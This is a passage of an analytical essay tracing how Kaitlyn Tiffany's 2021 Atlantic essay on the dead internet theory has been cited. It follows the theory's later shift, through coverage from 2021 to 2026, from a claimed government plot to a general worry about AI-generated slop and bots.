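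The platforms' own behaviour is more mixed. YouTube, Digg and Deezer all spent money on fighting bots, which they would be unlikely to do if they were part of the plot. But platforms that sell advertising can also gain from inflated audience figures, so they may not look for fakes as hard as they could. The believers were right to suspect this, but each company would have the same motive on its own, so the motive doesn't suggest that they coordinated.

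A government could still hide a campaign among all the commercial spam, and the amount of spam wouldn't reveal it.

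## Why the essay is cited in arguments about AI-generated content

Tiffany published her essay fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but people who argue about AI-generated content still cite it. Some cite it for the history of the dead internet theory, because The Atlantic is a more respectable source than the forum where the rumour appeared. Others quote its verdict on the theory. More recently, writers have used the essay to show how far-fetched the theory seemed before ChatGPT.

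### Coverage from 2021 to 2024

The first articles relied on Tiffany for basic facts. Futurism cited The Atlantic for when the internet had supposedly died. Boing Boing quoted her account of the theory's origin, then blamed "snake oil salesmen" who had promised great psychological returns from Big Data. The French newspaper Ouest-France also drew heavily on her essay in 2021. Its editors might well have hesitated to print the ideas of someone called IlluminatiPirate without an established magazine to cite.

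Ouest-France was less sympathetic than Tiffany, though. She had set the believers apart from other conspiracy theorists, whereas the newspaper compared their theory to flat Earth beliefs and COVID-19 conspiracy theories. It accepted that bots produce some content but considered the theory unrealistic.

These articles drew on the same essay, so they don't independently confirm the theory's history. Later summaries also shortened that history. In *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, Rogelberg (2025) wrote that the theory began with IlluminatiPirate's 2021 post and gave the Atlantic headline as the next event, leaving out the older posts that IlluminatiPirate claimed to be building on.

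Writers connected the essay with AI-generated content even before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That October, an article in The Swaddle about AI taking over online content quoted Tiffany's remark that the believers "kind of have a point". It also reported a forecast by Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies that AI would generate nearly 99% of the internet by 2025 or 2026. Shoup had allowed until 2030, and he was describing a scenario in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, "gets loose". The article ended by suggesting that the theory may have been "an oracle". Tiffany's remark was about what people had noticed by 2021, so it did not support a forecast about 2025.

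The theory could also spread without Tiffany. Robert Mariani discussed it at length in The New Atlantis in 2023 without naming her, and traced it directly to the forum.

An early 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article on the dead internet theory attributed the phrase "paranoid fantasy" to Tiffany, who had been quoting Caroline Busta. The mistake made Tiffany sound harsher than she was. Wikipedia now credits Busta.

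### Altman, Ohanian and the revival of 2025

In May 2025, Issie Lapowsky wrote in Bloomberg that tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney had made the theory "look downright prophetic". The theory got much more attention in early September, when Sam Altman's post about "LLM-run twitter accounts" went viral. Many people found the post funny coming from the head of OpenAI. *Sam Altman Says He's Suddenly Worried Dead Internet Theory Is Coming True* (Landymore, 2025) covered it under a summary that ended "and god knows who's responsible". One X user replied to Altman with a parody of ChatGPT's flattery that began "You're absolutely right!"

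A week later, in a Time article also available as Mykonos Ticker's *What to Know About the “Dead Internet” Theory*, Nikita Ostrovsky used Tiffany's essay to show what people thought of the theory before ChatGPT. Ostrovsky recalled that the idea of robots running the internet had "sounded far-fetched" in 2021, mentioned the headline "Wrong but Feels True", and concluded that IlluminatiPirate's vision was now "more plausible than ever". The contrast is fair as far as the technology goes, but one headline is weak evidence of what people generally believed in 2021, and "Feels True" is sympathetic to the theory.

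Ostrovsky's most striking example was "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed journalist. Wired and at least five other outlets took down Blanchard's stories after the author turned out to be an AI. The case shows that generated text can get past professional editors, but not how often this happens.

Altman posted on the subject again the following Monday, writing that "real people have picked up quirks of LLM-speak". If they have, an account that sounds like a language model is more likely to belong to a person, which makes the impression Altman gave in his first post, that models run many accounts, less reliable. Tiffany's point about people who act like bots raises the same problem.

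In October, Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, told the hosts of the TBPN podcast that "so much of the internet is now just dead". According to Rogelberg, he blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". He thought "proof of life", such as live viewers, had become valuable for holding attention. He expected the next generation of social media to be "verifiably human", like the group chats where he now got his best information. Later that month he reportedly told Kevin Rose, a founder of Digg, that the theory "is real".

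Ohanian knew a lot about running a site full of strangers, but he also had a commercial interest. He and Rose relaunched Digg in January 2026, and a new site would benefit if people believed the old ones were full of bots. Bots were part of the reason Digg closed its open beta two months later, which suggests he was at least sincere about the problem.

Coverage of his remarks overstated the evidence more than he did. Rogelberg wrote that data from security companies "increasingly confirms the worldview of the IlluminatiPirate", citing two figures for bot traffic, both below half. Neither figure concerns control of the global population, which Rogelberg had listed as part of the theory. The following July, Fortune (2026) called the former conspiracy theory "a measurable fact" because security companies agreed that "bots outnumber humans online", although the companies had counted only traffic.

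Daily Maverick (2025) was more sceptical of Altman and Ohanian. It placed their alarm in a longer history in which the internet had already changed several times and a few large companies had gained most of the power. This account is closer to Tiffany's complaint about platforms than to anything in Altman's post.

### From a government plot to AI slop

Most people who now mention the dead internet theory keep its claim that bots and AI-generated content have displaced human activity online, but drop its claim that a conspiracy is behind this. IlluminatiPirate had treated the first claim as only the "setup" for the second.

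Tiffany's essay may have contributed to the change in the theory's meaning. Near the start, Tiffany explained the theory as the idea that the internet "has been almost entirely taken over by artificial intelligence". A reader who stopped there would have learned something close to its current meaning, although she also described the alleged plot.

The newer meaning became common in 2024, when AI-generated pictures of "Shrimp Jesus", which merged Jesus with crustaceans, spread on Facebook. Some had more than 20,000 likes and comments. People began to call such material AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated content made in bulk, usually for clicks or advertising money. The Conversation used the shrimp pictures to introduce the theory, which it defined, without including a plot, as the claim that AI agents create most online activity and content. O'Sullivan wrote in *What Is Dead Internet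 Theory?* that the concept had "taken on a whole new meaning", and that readers who had come across bot posts on X or creepy AI pictures on Facebook were probably seeing the theory "in action".

Not everyone adopted this meaning. Prospect described the theory as a "joke-cum-conspiracy" in which the reader is the last person on the internet and everyone else is a bot. That version is about the fear of being alone, and even a few million AI-generated pictures of shrimp wouldn't make it true.

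Researchers have also used the theory without its claim of a conspiracy. A 2025 article in the Journal of Cancer Education applied it to how patients feel when they discover that the support they found in an online forum came from a language model, which is a serious problem whether or not a government is involved. The article's definition of the theory drew partly on the glossary of a 2023 book, *The Metaweb*, but left out the book's claim that the purpose of the AI content was "to manipulate the world population".

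By late 2026 the phrase was familiar enough for general-interest sites. LADbible's *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026) applied it to AI-generated characters that had gained tens of thousands of followers. If most of those followers are people, this is an odd example of a dead internet, because the audience is human. Paul (2026), in *What is the 'Dead Internet Theory' and should humanity be worried?*, an Engadget explainer from November, asked whether people could still connect with each other online as AI-generated content takes over. Engadget's page tags list the source of the idea as "Competitor Analysis" and the intent as "Evergreen", so the editors probably expected people to keep searching for the phrase.

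Governments still feature in some of the discussion. Salon's *The internet isn't dead. It's even worse* (2026) opens with Ukrainian drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. According to its subheading, the strikes had not knocked out Russia's "digital troll army". The fear is of a covert campaign by one state, which is much more believable than a secret takeover of the whole internet.

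Because the meaning of "dead internet theory" has changed, it is easy to say that Tiffany was right or wrong without specifying what about. She was judging a theory about a takeover in 2016 and a government plot, and an AI-generated shrimp picture from 2024 has no bearing on either. Someone who uses the term to mean that there is a lot of AI slop can still look at Facebook and conclude that The Atlantic was wrong to reject the theory. Her defenders can also claim too much. Nobody has found the plot, which supports her on that point, but this doesn't show that she knew how much of the internet was artificial in 2021 or foresaw what language models would do to it.

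### Writers who think the theory is coming true

In a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Mariani agreed with Tiffany that the theory was false at the time, but warned that it was "dangerously close to being vindicated as the Dead Internet Prophecy", because language models were about to give "superpowers" to the people behind spam sites and bot accounts. He imagined a 2026 in which bots had overrun open sites such as Reddit and 4chan, while everyone else had retreated to "isolated clubhouses" that demanded payment or proof of identity. Ohanian's remark about group chats fits the clubhouse prediction quite well, but it is harder to check whether most 4chan users are now bots.

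One of Mariani's remedies was a subscription of a few dollars a month that would verify a user on every major platform. At $3 a month, a person would pay $36 a year, while someone with 100,000 bots would pay $3.6 million. This could work well against spam. But if Tiffany was right that platforms reward people for repeating each other, the repetition would continue even if the subscription kept out every bot.

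Mariani also suggested that communities don't really need to tell people from bots, as long as the bots behave well. He pointed out that Reddit's founders had filled the early site with fake accounts, and that real users had followed their example. But people wrote the fake accounts' posts, so the example doesn't show that a community can grow around machines, only that it can grow around false names, which 4chan's users already knew. Mariani himself seemed uneasy about the idea, since he ended by worrying about the loss of "authentic camaraderie".

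The linguist Adam Aleksic, whom Ostrovsky interviewed for Time, also agreed with Tiffany about 2021, saying that nobody then had AI that could run believable accounts on a large scale. But he said the former "lunatic fringe conspiracy theory" was now "looking a lot more real". He thought platforms had a business interest in slop because it let them pay human creators less.

Aleksic also said that "we are starting to become more like the bots", which sounds almost exactly like Tiffany. But she thought platforms trained people to repeat the same reactions, while he thought people pick up language from what they read, including text by language models. Ostrovsky's evidence was that "delve" and "meticulous", which ChatGPT often uses, became more common in conversational podcasts after ChatGPT's release. This supports Aleksic's explanation better than Tiffany's, because people can start saying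 "delve" without their opinions becoming more predictable.

Lapowsky's account in Bloomberg gave people an even smaller role than Tiffany's essay did. In Tiffany's loop, people write the posts and supply the outrage. Lapowsky described AI-generated content made to suit AI-powered recommendation systems, a loop that threatened "to turn humans into bystanders". Both accounts could be accurate, for different years or platforms.

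The Spectator went furthest, claiming that the theory "isn't wrong" and is "becoming true", whether one blames "the Man" or capitalism. But for the believers, who was to blame was the whole point. If capitalism is responsible, what is coming true is closer to Tiffany's view than to IlluminatiPirate's.

### The theory without the conspiracy

Some academics have defended the part of the theory they find reasonable. In a 2024 opinion piece in the journal AI & Society, Yoshija Walter wrote that AI-generated content had made a once speculative theory observable. Hal Berghel built on this in the magazine Computer in 2026, with a "leaner" theory "stripped of paranoia, prejudice, politics and polemic". In this version, algorithms and generative AI produce a great deal of content, some people can't tell it from human work, and mistrust and misinformation follow. Berghel called it "a mistake of the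 first order" to dismiss these criticisms along with the conspiracy.

Berghel and Tiffany both rejected the alleged plot but accepted a smaller point. Tiffany's point was mostly about people and platforms, while Berghel's depends on generative AI, so it could hardly have been a defence of the believers in 2021.

A sceptic might object to calling the narrower version the dead internet theory. Few people deny that there is a lot of AI-generated content or that it can fool readers, and using the name gives IlluminatiPirate credit for things the thread didn't show. The best reply is that the public already uses the name this way, and if an expert answers "that's a conspiracy theory", people may think their complaint about slop is paranoid too.

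The name confuses academics too. In a 2025 book chapter, Carlos Diaz Ruiz divided the theory into a "weak" version, in which elites use bots to shape public discussion, and a "strong" one, in which society has already collapsed and aliens or an advanced AI keep people online to hide the collapse. The weak version still includes the plot that Berghel removed.

### People and bots together

Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, objects to the word "dead" and argues for "Zombie Internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*). In Koebler's description, people talk to bots and to each other, and some create AI agents and send them to talk to strangers. Some use AI to write to people who don't, while others give heartfelt advice on Reddit to an account that a marketing firm runs.

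Koebler agrees with Tiffany that people are still online and are responsible for much of what has gone wrong there. He blames "influencer hustlebros" who teach each other to automate YouTube channels for money, not a secret government plan. According to Willison, Koebler also thinks AI is starting to distort how people write even when they don't use it.

Koebler disagrees with Tiffany about what a bot is. Tiffany compared people with bots, which assumes that the two groups are separate, but many of Koebler's examples belong to both. If someone has a political opinion, asks a language model to write it up as ten posts, and then answers the replies personally, the account is neither a bot nor an ordinary human account. Such accounts also complicate the displacement claim, because a count of bots and people could change a good deal depending on how they were classified.

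By September 2026, Koebler's complaint had become more specific. Koebler (2026) argued in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that agents now had enough power and permission to be "extremely annoying online", which implies that people are still there to be annoyed.
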